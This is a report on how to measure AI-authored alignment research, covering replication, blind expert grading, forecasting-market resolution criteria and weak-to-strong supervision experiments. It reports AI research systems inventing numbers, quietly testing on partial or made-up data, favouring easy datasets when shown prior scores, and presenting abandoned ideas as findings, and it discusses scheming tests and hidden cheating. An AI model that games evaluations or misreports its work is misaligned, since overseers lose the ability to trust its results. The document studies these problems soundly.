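Replication tests whether a result holds up when someone else repeats the work. It can mean several things, which differ a lot in cost:

| What someone repeats | Who could do it | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own code | An assistant or an AI agent | Invented numbers, code that doesn't run | Faults in the code or data |
| The method, with new code written from the paper | A researcher in the field | Bugs, methods that the paper misdescribes | Results that hold only for one dataset |
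| The experiment, with new data or models | A team with a computing budget | Findings that don't generalise | A correct finding that nobody needs |

Beel and colleagues gave the first AI Scientist a simple film-recommendation program and two starting ideas for making such programs use less energy. The system proposed ten more ideas. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers that rerunning the code would have exposed.

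The system was also supposed to compare four settings of a testing procedure but left the setting at 2 throughout, so anyone rerunning the code would have got the same invalid result. These failure rates are out of date because the system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but it still matters whether an experiment is valid as well as reproducible.

Luo and colleagues found subtler problems in two later systems. They created 20 datasets at several levels of difficulty, hid the levels, and asked each system to choose four datasets for testing its method. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose about equally from all levels when it was shown no earlier results. When it was shown the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from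 18.0 to 47.1 per cent.

Both systems also sometimes tested on a small part of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper. Someone who reran the code would get the published result, and would find the problem only by comparing the code with the paper. However, neither system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures.

The cost depends mainly on who does the work. Preparing the film-recommendation program took a student 15 hours. If writing new code for a typical safety paper takes 20 hours, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, 100 papers would cost $300,000, not including computing. An AI agent at $4 an hour would cost $8,000 for the same hours. Agents may soon be good enough to do this. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. But a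 model that checks a paper it wrote may repeat its original mistake.

Checking a random sample of papers takes less work than checking all of them. If 18 of 30 sampled papers replicate, an observer can estimate the replication rate at 60 per cent, give or take about 18 points. The observer can use this estimate to discount a yearly total, but not to weight individual papers outside the sample.

### Expert grading

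Experts can judge things the other measures don't capture, including whether a research question was worth asking. The fairest test is a blind comparison, in which graders read AI and human work on similar problems without knowing which is which.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned research ideas, some by experts and some by a language model, to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Before being carried out, the AI ideas had scored higher than the human ones. Afterwards, their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas no longer led, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Grading only the proposals would therefore have overstated the value of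 the AI ideas.

Blind graders can still miss copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search 50 AI-generated research documents for borrowed ideas. The experts found that 24 per cent, without giving credit, paraphrased existing methods or borrowed heavily from them. Luo and colleagues note that AI systems can copy in ways that traditional plagiarism detectors miss. Automated novelty checks can fail too. The first AI Scientist searched a paper database by keyword and labelled all 12 ideas in the film-recommendation test as new, including several well-known techniques. Graders of AI papers should therefore have time to search for earlier versions of each idea.

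Kirgis and colleagues gave up blind grading to get graders who knew the questions thoroughly. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which many people would call safety research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its previous inputs.

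The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

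The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches. But within ten hours they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Weighting by replication would have given these papers credit for their working code, even though they made little progress on the questions.

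The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the study. Two papers are a small sample, although a run on the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. A later study could reduce the bias by having independent experts grade the human and AI papers with the names removed, though they would know the question less well.

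The scores also show why averaging the criteria isn't enough. The four criteria average 2.0 for the personas paper and 1.75 for the tabular paper, so weighting by the average would treat the two as nearly equal, even though one grader found that the tabular paper's conclusions didn't follow from its evidence. A better rule would give no weight to a paper that fails on correctness, however original it is.

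Several experts should grade each paper, because individual opinions vary so much. If a share r of the variation in one grader's scores reflects a judgement that graders have in common, the share for the average of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variance in conference reviewers' scores reflects judgments the reviewers share. At that level of agreement, shared judgment accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the average score with three graders and 83 per cent with five. Adding graders can't correct a mistake that they all make.

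AI graders would be cheaper, but a strict one can look accurate just because it rejects most papers. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either rejected paper, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might reject everything. The first AI Scientist's reviewer nearly did, rejecting all seven of the system's manuscripts and nine of ten human papers, although half of those ten had passed human review. Automated signs of poor reasoning, such as SciSlopBench's, would also need testing on good AI papers before anyone used them as weights.

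### Twenty papers and three rankings

The next table compares the three weights on twenty invented safety papers. AI did most of the work at every stage of papers 1 to 8, and people led the other twelve. Citations are from the first two years. Independent researchers ran experiments to try to replicate ten results from each paper, and five experts graded every paper from 1 to 6. Ranks are in brackets.

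| Paper | Subject | Citations | Results replicated | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI) | First paper by a famous system | 120 (1) | 3 (16) | 2.6 (15) |
| 2 (AI) | Jailbreak method | 45 (4) | 9 (5=) | 4.0 (8) |
| 3 (AI) | Benchmark | 60 (3) | 10 (1=) | 3.4 (11) |
| 4 (AI) | Predicting refusals | 8 (13) | 10 (1=) | 3.6 (10) |
| 5 (AI) | Unimportant negative result | 1 (19) | 10 (1=) | 1.8 (19) |
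| 6 (AI) | Training method | 12 (11) | 4 (15) | 2.2 (17) |
| 7 (AI) | Argument that a plan is safe | 3 (17) | None to test (18=) | 2.0 (18) |
| 8 (AI) | Old method under a new name | 20 (8) | 9 (5=) | 1.4 (20) |
| 9 | Benchmark | 90 (2) | 8 (8=) | 4.2 (7) |
| 10 | Interpretability tool | 30 (6) | 7 (10=) | 5.0 (3) |
| 11 | Test for scheming | 25 (7) | 6 (12=) | 4.8 (4) |
| 12 | New threat model | 5 (15) | None to test (18=) | 5.6 (1) |
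| 13 | Monitoring method | 15 (10) | 9 (5=) | 5.2 (2) |
| 14 | Robustness test | 10 (12) | 5 (14) | 3.0 (13) |
| 15 | Jailbreak defence | 40 (5) | 2 (17) | 2.8 (14) |
| 16 | Honesty training | 18 (9) | 8 (8=) | 4.6 (5) |
| 17 | Repeat of an earlier study | 2 (18) | 10 (1=) | 3.8 (9) |
| 18 | Theory of agency | 4 (16) | None to test (18=) | 4.4 (6) |
| 19 | Measurement of sycophancy | 7 (14) | 7 (10=) | 3.2 (12) |
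| 20 | Interpretability case study | 0 (20) | 6 (12=) | 2.4 (16) |

None of the five most cited papers is in the experts' top five. Paper 5 ties for first place on replication, but the experts rank it second to last. Paper 12, which the experts rank first, ties for last on replication because it contains no experiment.

The comparison of totals below uses a replication weight, which is the share of the ten results that replicated, and an expert weight, which is the 1-to-6 score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

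| Weight | AI-authored total | Human-led total | AI-authored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Citations | 269 | 246 | 52% |
| Replication | 5.5 | 6.8 | 45% |
| Expert grade | 2.6 | 7.4 | 26% |

AI produced just over half of this research when papers are weighted by citations, and about a quarter when they are weighted by expert grades. Paper 1 accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the citation-weighted share would be 38 per cent. With all twenty papers included but weighted by the logarithm of their citations, the share would be 43 per cent. A forecaster has to choose the weighting before seeing these results, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to defend a wide range of answers.

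### When nobody can check the answer

Paper 12 is an example of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He contrasts it with two kinds of work that are easier to evaluate. In "number-go-up" work, success means improving a clear measure. In "normal science", people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation.

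Replication doesn't help in judging conceptual papers, and expert grades are less reliable for them. Carlsmith points out that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a panel's grades depend on who chose the panel. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is well made while disagreeing about its conclusion, so a high grade for conceptual work may reflect how well it is argued more than whether it is true.

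Bowkis and colleagues think the problem extends to experiments. Checking that code runs is a "crisp" task, with a clear right answer. Deciding what a result implies about a more powerful system is "fuzzy", and they distrust human judgement on such tasks. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an aether. Expert graders in 1880 would presumably have given high marks to good papers about the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected the mistake, but a developer that makes a similar mistake about an AI system may release the system before anyone finds out.

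Errors shared by several papers are another problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the successor is scheming, and each paper reports a test that an honest successor always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case any successor would pass, ten passes reduce it only to about 17 per cent.

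A weighted count would add up these papers as if each supplied separate evidence. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n papers, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten papers are worth about 1.8. The formula is hard to use in practice, because some shared errors come from assumptions that nobody has noticed. Papers by the same model are especially likely to have them, as they come from the same training data and the same training process. One flawed measure can also spread the problem, if many agents go on to optimise against it.

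Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. For example, researchers have shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, and that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can hide cheating without stopping it. Other teams can repeat these experiments and test rival explanations. This is in some ways easier than in biology or physics, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Work that agents can score on a benchmark is even easier to check.

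The reply works well for individual results, and experiments probably make up most published safety research. In the LessWrong count, for example, papers on interpretability far outnumber those on policy and strategy. The reply works less well for judging whether a whole system is safe, which Carlsmith agrees is at least partly conceptual. An observer can therefore weight experimental papers by replication and expert grades, group those that share a model or a main assumption, and report conceptual papers separately. Some claims in conceptual papers will become testable later, as early arguments about deceptive AI did, and graders can then revise the papers' weights.

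## Writing a question that can be resolved

Two people can agree about what researchers did in a given year and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. Forecasting platforms try to prevent this with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. These rules can matter more than the question's headline. In one forecasting contest, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from 80 per cent down to 5 per cent, depending on what counted as an "AI created song".

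For AI-authored papers, the criteria need to specify the event, how much of the work AI must have done, which venues count, the closing date, the source of evidence, and who decides unclear cases.

### Kalshi's question about bylines

Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) was a market on an American exchange where people trade on future events. It opened on 17 June 2025, had $30,382 in trades and resolved No.

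| What the criteria must fix | Kalshi's rule | What the rule left open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A paper lists an AI as an author | Whether a company's name can stand for its AI |
| Involvement threshold | None | AI could have done 1 per cent of the work or all of it |
| Venue | NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, but no preprints | Whether workshop papers count |
| Date | Published before 1 January 2026 | Whether a paper presented in December but printed later counts |
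| Source | The three conferences | What to use if their records are unclear |
| Unclear cases | The exchange decides | How it would weigh the wording against the purpose |

The gap in the first row has since become a practical problem. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes a mathematics paper whose only listed author is "OpenAI". An OpenAI researcher explained that the result was the whole company's achievement. If the paper had appeared at ICML, people who had bet on Yes could have argued that it counted, but the argument would have been weak because OpenAI is a company and not an AI system.

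The market's outcome depended mostly on the conferences' authorship rules. NeurIPS, for example, doesn't accept AI systems as authors. If a team had added a chatbot's name to research done by people and the conference had allowed it, the market would have resolved Yes. When the market opened, ICLR had already held its 2025 conference and the submission deadlines for ICML and NeurIPS had passed, so progress in AI during the second half of the year could hardly have affected the answer.

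### The same question with a later date

Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities instead of trading, has a similar question with a later deadline. *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* names the same three conferences and covers the period before 2028. In June 2026 the forecast was 63 per cent, from 118 forecasters. The question belongs to a series that ChristianWilliams (2025) announced in *Forecast AI 2027* as a test of a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027.

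The Metaculus forecast was higher in October 2025, at 75 per cent. AI systems became much more capable over the next eight months, so doubts about their ability probably do not explain the fall. Forecasters may have become more confident that the conferences would keep their rules, or noticed that less time remained.

The question could still resolve Yes without any change in AI if one of the three conferences began to allow AI authors, because a paper could then qualify at the next conference. Wang (2026), in *[CFP] AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026 (deadline Aug 29)*, announced a December workshop on authorship and peer review where the programme chairs of all three will discuss how to redesign their venues.

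### Six questions and three papers

Metaculus has three related questions. *When will an AI-written paper first get published* covers the 50 highest journals in the Scimago ranking, which is based on citations. *When will a computer program be listed as an author* covers the *Annals of Mathematics*. *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post* is about the first time the forum's editors recommend such a post to readers without anyone having revealed that AI wrote it.

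On Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, the question *Will a Large Language Model be listed as an author* covered any peer-reviewed paper up to the end of 2025 if the question's creator judged the venue reputable.

The following table applies all six questions to papers discussed earlier. For Metaculus, the answers follow the wording of each question's title.

| Question | AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper | Zochi's ACL paper | An Agents4Science paper |
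|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, three conferences in 2025 | No, withdrawn before publication | No, wrong conference | No, wrong conference |
| Metaculus, three conferences before 2028 | No, withdrawn before publication | No, wrong conference | No, wrong conference |
| Metaculus, top-50 journal | No, not in a journal | No, not in a journal | No, not in a journal |
| Metaculus, *Annals of Mathematics* | No, wrong venue | No, wrong venue | No, wrong venue |
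| Metaculus, curated LessWrong post | No, not a forum post | No, not a forum post | No, not a forum post |
| Manifold, any reputable venue in 2025 | No, withdrawn before publication | No, if the byline names only people | Depends on whether the creator considers the conference reputable |

Seventeen of the eighteen answers are No, and none of them depends on how much of the research AI did.

Forecasters' dates are also less reliable than they look. In early June 2026, the median date from 23 forecasters for a top-50 journal was 12 November 2027. Later that month, with 24 forecasters, the median on Metaculus was 1 February 2028, a shift of nearly three months. For the LessWrong question, the median of 14 forecasters was 4 September 2025, which had passed nine months earlier, though the question was still open. Either most of them had stopped updating their forecasts, or the event had happened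 and nobody had found out. The second possibility is hard to exclude because, as worded, the question can resolve only after someone reveals who wrote the post.

### Criteria that don't rely on the byline

Other question writers have used acknowledgements instead. Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper such that some result was* required Tao to acknowledge explicitly that AI had solved a result in his paper, but didn't require an AI system in the byline. It resolved Yes more than two years before its deadline. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4* accepts either an AI first author or an AI credited with major contributions both to choosing what to prove and to the proof. That comes much closer to testing whether AI did the research, but it still depends on what the authors choose to report.

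Manifold's question *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write*, about a paper in a leading philosophy journal, addresses the most potential difficulties. It lists the eligible journals, sets a minimum of 3,000 words, and excludes articles that are mainly empirical or mathematical. People may not suggest the topic or help with the content. The question still resolves Yes if the journal accepts the paper but withdraws it on learning that AI wrote it.

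The question requires that neither reviewers nor editors know that AI wrote the paper, which undermines its other conditions. The rule keeps reviewers from being biased, but an honest author can't satisfy it because most journals require authors to disclose AI use. Somebody would have to deceive a journal and then admit it, and a commenter doubted that an academic would risk a career for this.

### How often questions resolve badly

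Platforms annul a question when they can't determine a fair answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8 per cent. They also had AI agents write 1,499 questions on current events, and an expert checked 100 of these by hand. Three needed to be annulled, each because the data source was unavailable or had never published the necessary figure. A question should therefore name a second source in case the first fails.

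The only figures for AI questions are guesses. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, guessed that 33 per cent of AI questions on Metaculus and 66 per cent of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to move his forecast by more than 10 points. He estimated that under 5 per cent of markets on all subjects were contentious on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet in cryptocurrency. An ambiguous question often resolves without trouble because the answer may be the same under every reading, so a third of AI questions on Metaculus could be ambiguous even if it annuls far fewer.

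AI-authored papers will probably include borderline cases. People made the figures for Zochi's paper and chose among the AI Scientist's drafts, and reasonable people could disagree about whether either case counts as AI authorship.

### Who should decide unclear cases

On Kalshi, a staff member decides how a question resolves. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case in which traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that some news outlets called a suit and others didn't, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No. This kind of vote rewards people for guessing how others will vote, so it is a poor way to determine who designed an experiment.

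Named judges can bring expertise, but they may have a stake in the result. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt, which Litt will settle. Judges can also decline or never be found. A Manifold user planned to ask the researcher Richard Ngo to judge a market on whether AI would outperform human peer reviewers. If Ngo declined, the user would settle the market at his own estimate, and he promised to sell his holdings first if the answer was in serious doubt.

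A resolution council is a standing group that gives its best estimate when a question comes due. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) uses one for questions with no obvious data source, such as when AI will be the main designer behind 15 per cent of new American patents. A council can settle almost anything if someone pays for it and its members are still willing to serve. Several judges also make fewer mistakes than one. If each of three judges classifies a paper correctly 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

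Random audits are a good way to check counts. If the main tracks accept 1,200 safety papers a year and an investigator needs three hours to go through each paper's logs, checking every paper would take 3,600 hours, while checking a random sample of 100 would take 300.

AI resolvers are the cheapest option. Bosse and colleagues' resolver made four errors in the 100 questions an expert checked, and they estimate its true error rate at 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. The AI agents had most trouble confirming that something had not happened when few people would have reported it if it had. This is a serious weakness here, because a No means that no qualifying paper exists, and authors may have kept quiet about any that do. AI can search for candidate papers, but people should decide which ones qualify.

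### Definitions for three new questions

The three questions drafted below share these definitions:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI-authored | AI did more than half of the work at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Judges skip a stage that the paper doesn't have. |
| Safety paper | The main subject is on a fixed list: misalignment and scheming, honesty and sycophancy, monitoring and control, jailbreaks and misuse, dangerous capabilities, or the interpretability of language models. |
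| Main track | The main programme of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or ACL, excluding workshops and position papers. |
| Accepted | The conference notified the authors of acceptance, even if they later withdrew the paper. |
| Panel | Three named judges and two named substitutes. None may bet on the question, or judge work by an employer or a recent co-author. |

The panel should publish each question a month before it opens, invite objections, and keep the wording fixed once the month ends. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), a question about when AI could do a machine learning intern's work, gave its creator a similar month to amend the criteria.

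### A first event

An obvious first draft is:

> When will a peer-reviewed conference first accept an AI safety paper written by AI?

Some people would say this happened in 2025, when ACL accepted Zochi's jailbreak paper. Others would object that humans made the figures and wrote the replies to reviewers. Agents4Science also accepted AI-led papers that year, and the draft doesn't specify whether that venue counts.

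Adding the definitions and a later start date removes most of these disputes, but luck can still affect the result. If 20 developers each submitted five weak papers, each with the 5 per cent chance of acceptance from the simulation described earlier, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one paper would be accepted.

Requiring two acceptances out of five papers from the same developer makes it much harder to succeed by luck. A developer with weak papers would succeed about 2 per cent of the time, while one whose papers each had a 63 per cent chance of acceptance, the rate for the top quarter in that simulation, would succeed 93 per cent of the time. If 20 developers submit weak papers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37 per cent, down from 99 per cent when one acceptance is enough. Because 37 per cent is still high, the panel should publish how many developers tried.

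A developer could get around this by submitting 50 papers and afterwards presenting the luckiest five. It should therefore have to name its five before the conferences announce their decisions. The revised question is:

> Will conference main tracks accept at least two AI-authored safety papers from one developer between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, out of at most five that the developer registered in advance? Each developer may register once, in confidence, before the conferences decide on any of the registered papers. The developer gives the panel the logs and code for the accepted papers, and states what people did, including how many drafts they rejected. The panel takes acceptances from the conference's website or, if that is unavailable, from the published proceedings, then the acceptance letters. A paper that its authors withdraw after acceptance still counts, unless they or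 the conference find before resolution that its results were false. Two of the three judges must agree that a paper qualifies. The panel accepts evidence until 30 June 2029 and then resolves the question, with No as the default.

Zochi's paper would not have met this version's criteria, because it was a single paper and Intology had not registered it. This version will miss some other impressive results for the same reasons. But developers who want publicity have a reason to register, because an independent panel's decision would be better publicity than their own announcement.

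### A yearly count

Metaculus has already resolved a question about the number of papers of a certain kind at a conference. Metaculus' *How many papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference will have authors with* an Amazon affiliation resolved at 26, close to the forecast of 28.8. A similar first draft would be:

> How many AI-authored safety papers will NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL accept in 2027?

AI-authored papers are harder to count than Amazon's, because papers list their researchers' employers but not AI's share of the work. A count of papers that disclose AI use would depend on each conference's disclosure rules, and scores from AI-text detectors measure only the writing.

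Detector scores can give a rough idea of the number to expect. According to NeurIPS, Pangram classified 1 per cent of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, which would be about 55 of some 5,500 papers. If 8.3 per cent of those 55 were about safety, as in the LessWrong count for 2026, the conference accepted about five AI-written safety papers. The number of safety papers for which AI did most of the research could be higher or lower.

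A confidential survey is a better source. Suppose there are 1,200 safety papers and 15 of a random 300 turn out to be AI-authored. The estimate is 60 papers, give or take about 26, so the question should resolve to a range instead of an exact number.

Authors may still lie, so the panel should examine some papers' records. It would be tempting to scale up whatever it finds, but if it checked 30 of the 285 papers reported as human-led and found one hidden AI-authored paper, scaling would add 38 to the total (285/30 × 1,200/300). It should correct that one paper and publish the rate of concealment separately. The revised question is:

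> How many AI-authored safety papers will main tracks accept in 2027: under 10, 10 to 29, 30 to 99, or 100 or more? The panel uses the conferences' lists of accepted papers, then the published proceedings, then archived copies of the lists. A language model proposes safety papers from the titles and abstracts, and people check its selections and a random sample of the papers it left out. A paper accepted more than once counts once. The panel randomly chooses 300 safety papers and asks their authors to grade AI's part at each stage, promising not to tell the conferences. It examines the logs and drafts of every paper reported as AI-authored and of 30 others. The estimate is the AI-authored share of the papers with replies, multiplied by the total number of safety papers. Papers withdrawn after acceptance count, unless the authors or the conference find before 30 June 2028 that the results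 were false. Later findings don't change the answer. The panel decides unclear cases by majority and annuls the question if fewer than half of the authors reply.

The question needs a date after which new findings no longer count, or its answer would never be final. Kalshi's *IMOAI*, a contract on an AI mathematics prize, also ignores revisions made after it expires. A cutoff can produce odd results if the period is too short. *Mantic Monday* recounts how Kalshi settled a market on the Oscars' audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper published a higher one the next day. A six-month period gives other researchers some time to find false results.

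The question is annulled rather than resolved using the number of disclosed papers, because that number is a different quantity and forecasters who predicted one shouldn't be scored on the other. Researchers who publish AI-led papers may be less willing to reply than others, which would make the estimate too low.

### A quality-graded share

The closest existing model is Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* Three judges are to review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026, and the answer is Yes if AI agents did the research for at least ten. The main test is whether the person's whole contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. An equivalent first draft for safety would be:

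> Will at least half of the 20 best safety papers of 2028 be AI-authored?

Manifold's criteria don't specify who ranks the papers. Twenty heavily cited papers could differ greatly from twenty that experts admire. The judges will see only finished papers unless the authors share their prompts, and a short prompt can contain a study's main idea. In March 2026, two of the three judges had still not been chosen.

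Twenty papers are also too few to measure the share written by AI. If AI had written 40 per cent of all good safety papers, a random sample of 20 would include ten or more AI-written papers about 24 per cent of the time.

Grading a sample of both kinds of paper makes better use of the experts. If main tracks accept N₁ AI-authored safety papers with an average quality weight of w₁, and N₂ other safety papers with an average weight of w₂, then

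AI-authored share = N₁w₁ / (N₁w₁ + N₂w₂)

For example, 120 AI-authored papers with an average weight of 0.35 and 1,080 others with an average of 0.50 give a share of 7.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent unweighted. The revised question is:

What percentage of the safety research that main tracks accept in 2028 will be AI-authored, weighted by quality? To resolve this question, the panel repeats the 2027 survey for 2028 and draws at random 30 of the surveyed papers that are AI-authored (or takes all of them if there are fewer) and 30 others. It uses the conference's version of each paper, or the version in the proceedings if that is unavailable, or the authors' copy if neither is available. Before grading, the panel has someone rerun each paper's main experiment and compare the code with the paper. Papers without experiments skip this check. Three experts who have not worked with the authors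 then grade each paper from 1 to 6, with the names removed. If two experts' grades differ by three or more, a fourth expert grades the paper. A paper's weight is its average grade minus 1, divided by 5, or 0 if its central result fails the check. The 2027 rules for withdrawn papers apply, with a final date of 30 June 2029. If fewer than half of the surveyed authors reply, the panel annuls the question.

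The grading is affordable. It would cost $108,000 for sixty papers if three experts each spent four hours on every paper and were paid $150 an hour. Graders should report any paper they recognise despite the missing names, and the panel should publish the result with and without those grades.

The sampling error is still large. In the example, the published figure could easily fall between about 5 and 10 per cent. Forecasters would be predicting the panel's figure, so they should allow for this error as well as for their uncertainty about AI.

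### Precision against relevance

Kalshi's question was easy to settle and apparently caused no dispute, but its answer is weak evidence of AI's ability. The quality-graded share is much closer to what a funder would want to know, but measuring it takes years, requires a paid panel, and depends on grades that people could dispute.

A calculation with the first-event question illustrates the drawbacks of each side of this trade-off. Suppose a reader thinks a particular developer's system is equally likely to write strong papers or weak ones, and that the developer has a 30 per cent chance of registering five papers in either case.

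| Question about this developer | Belief that the papers are strong after Yes | After No |
|---|---|---|
| Byline question that conference rules decide | 50% | 50% |
| Two of five registered papers, no errors by the panel | 98% | 42% |
| Two of five registered papers, wrong answer 5% of the time | 84% | 42% |

A Yes to the registered question is strong evidence, but a No is weak evidence because the developer may not have registered. Careless judging weakens a Yes the most, because true Yeses are rare enough that mistaken ones would make up a noticeable share of all Yes answers. The panel should therefore spend most of its time on papers that seem to qualify.

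Extra precision is worth having when it makes people apply a threshold in the same way, but not when it comes from replacing AI's share of the work with something easier to look up, such as a byline. The yearly count is the best of the three drafts to fund first, because it doesn't depend on developers volunteering and its survey can be reused for the quality-graded share. Running a byline question alongside it costs almost nothing. If AI names began to appear in bylines while the surveyed count stayed flat, forecasters would know that the conferences had changed their rules.

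## Experiments that measure automated alignment research directly

Anyone who counts AI-authored papers has to find out how much of the work on each paper AI did. Experimenters can avoid this by giving AI agents an alignment problem with a measurable outcome, logging their work, and comparing the result with what people achieve. This produces an effect size, such as the share of a performance gap that the agents closed. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme ran two such experiments in 2026.

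### A weak teacher and a strong student

To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers use a small version of the problem in which a weak model, the teacher, labels training data for a stronger model, the student. The teacher gets some labels wrong, and the goal is for the student to outperform it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to automated alignment researchers. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

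They scored each training method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents closed 96 per cent of the gap that remained after the researchers' work, since (0.97 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.96. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling were 80 per cent, the researchers' result would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6 per cent and the agents' to 79.4 per cent.

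Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. This method had a PGR of 0.68, about three times the best human result.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing. If the two people worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate in Chen and colleagues' later study, their labour cost $16,800. On those assumptions, the agents worked about seven times as many hours as the people for a similar amount of money.

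The people also had a narrower task, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works on new data.

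As a stricter test, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied the two best methods to other subjects. It reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code.

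The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model improved by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If their account is right, the team did not test the 0.97 method at that scale. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, so the failure is weak evidence about the method.

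Even vague human guidance made a large difference. The researchers gave each agent a different hint about where to start, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Nine agents without hints soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under 0.69. The hints therefore raised the best PGR by at least 0.28, though this compares only two teams of agents. In early tests, prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the agents less effective, because they could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

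### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could also reduce well-known alignment failures. For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. On each attempt, an agent proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. An automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

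For each benchmark, the team calculated

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

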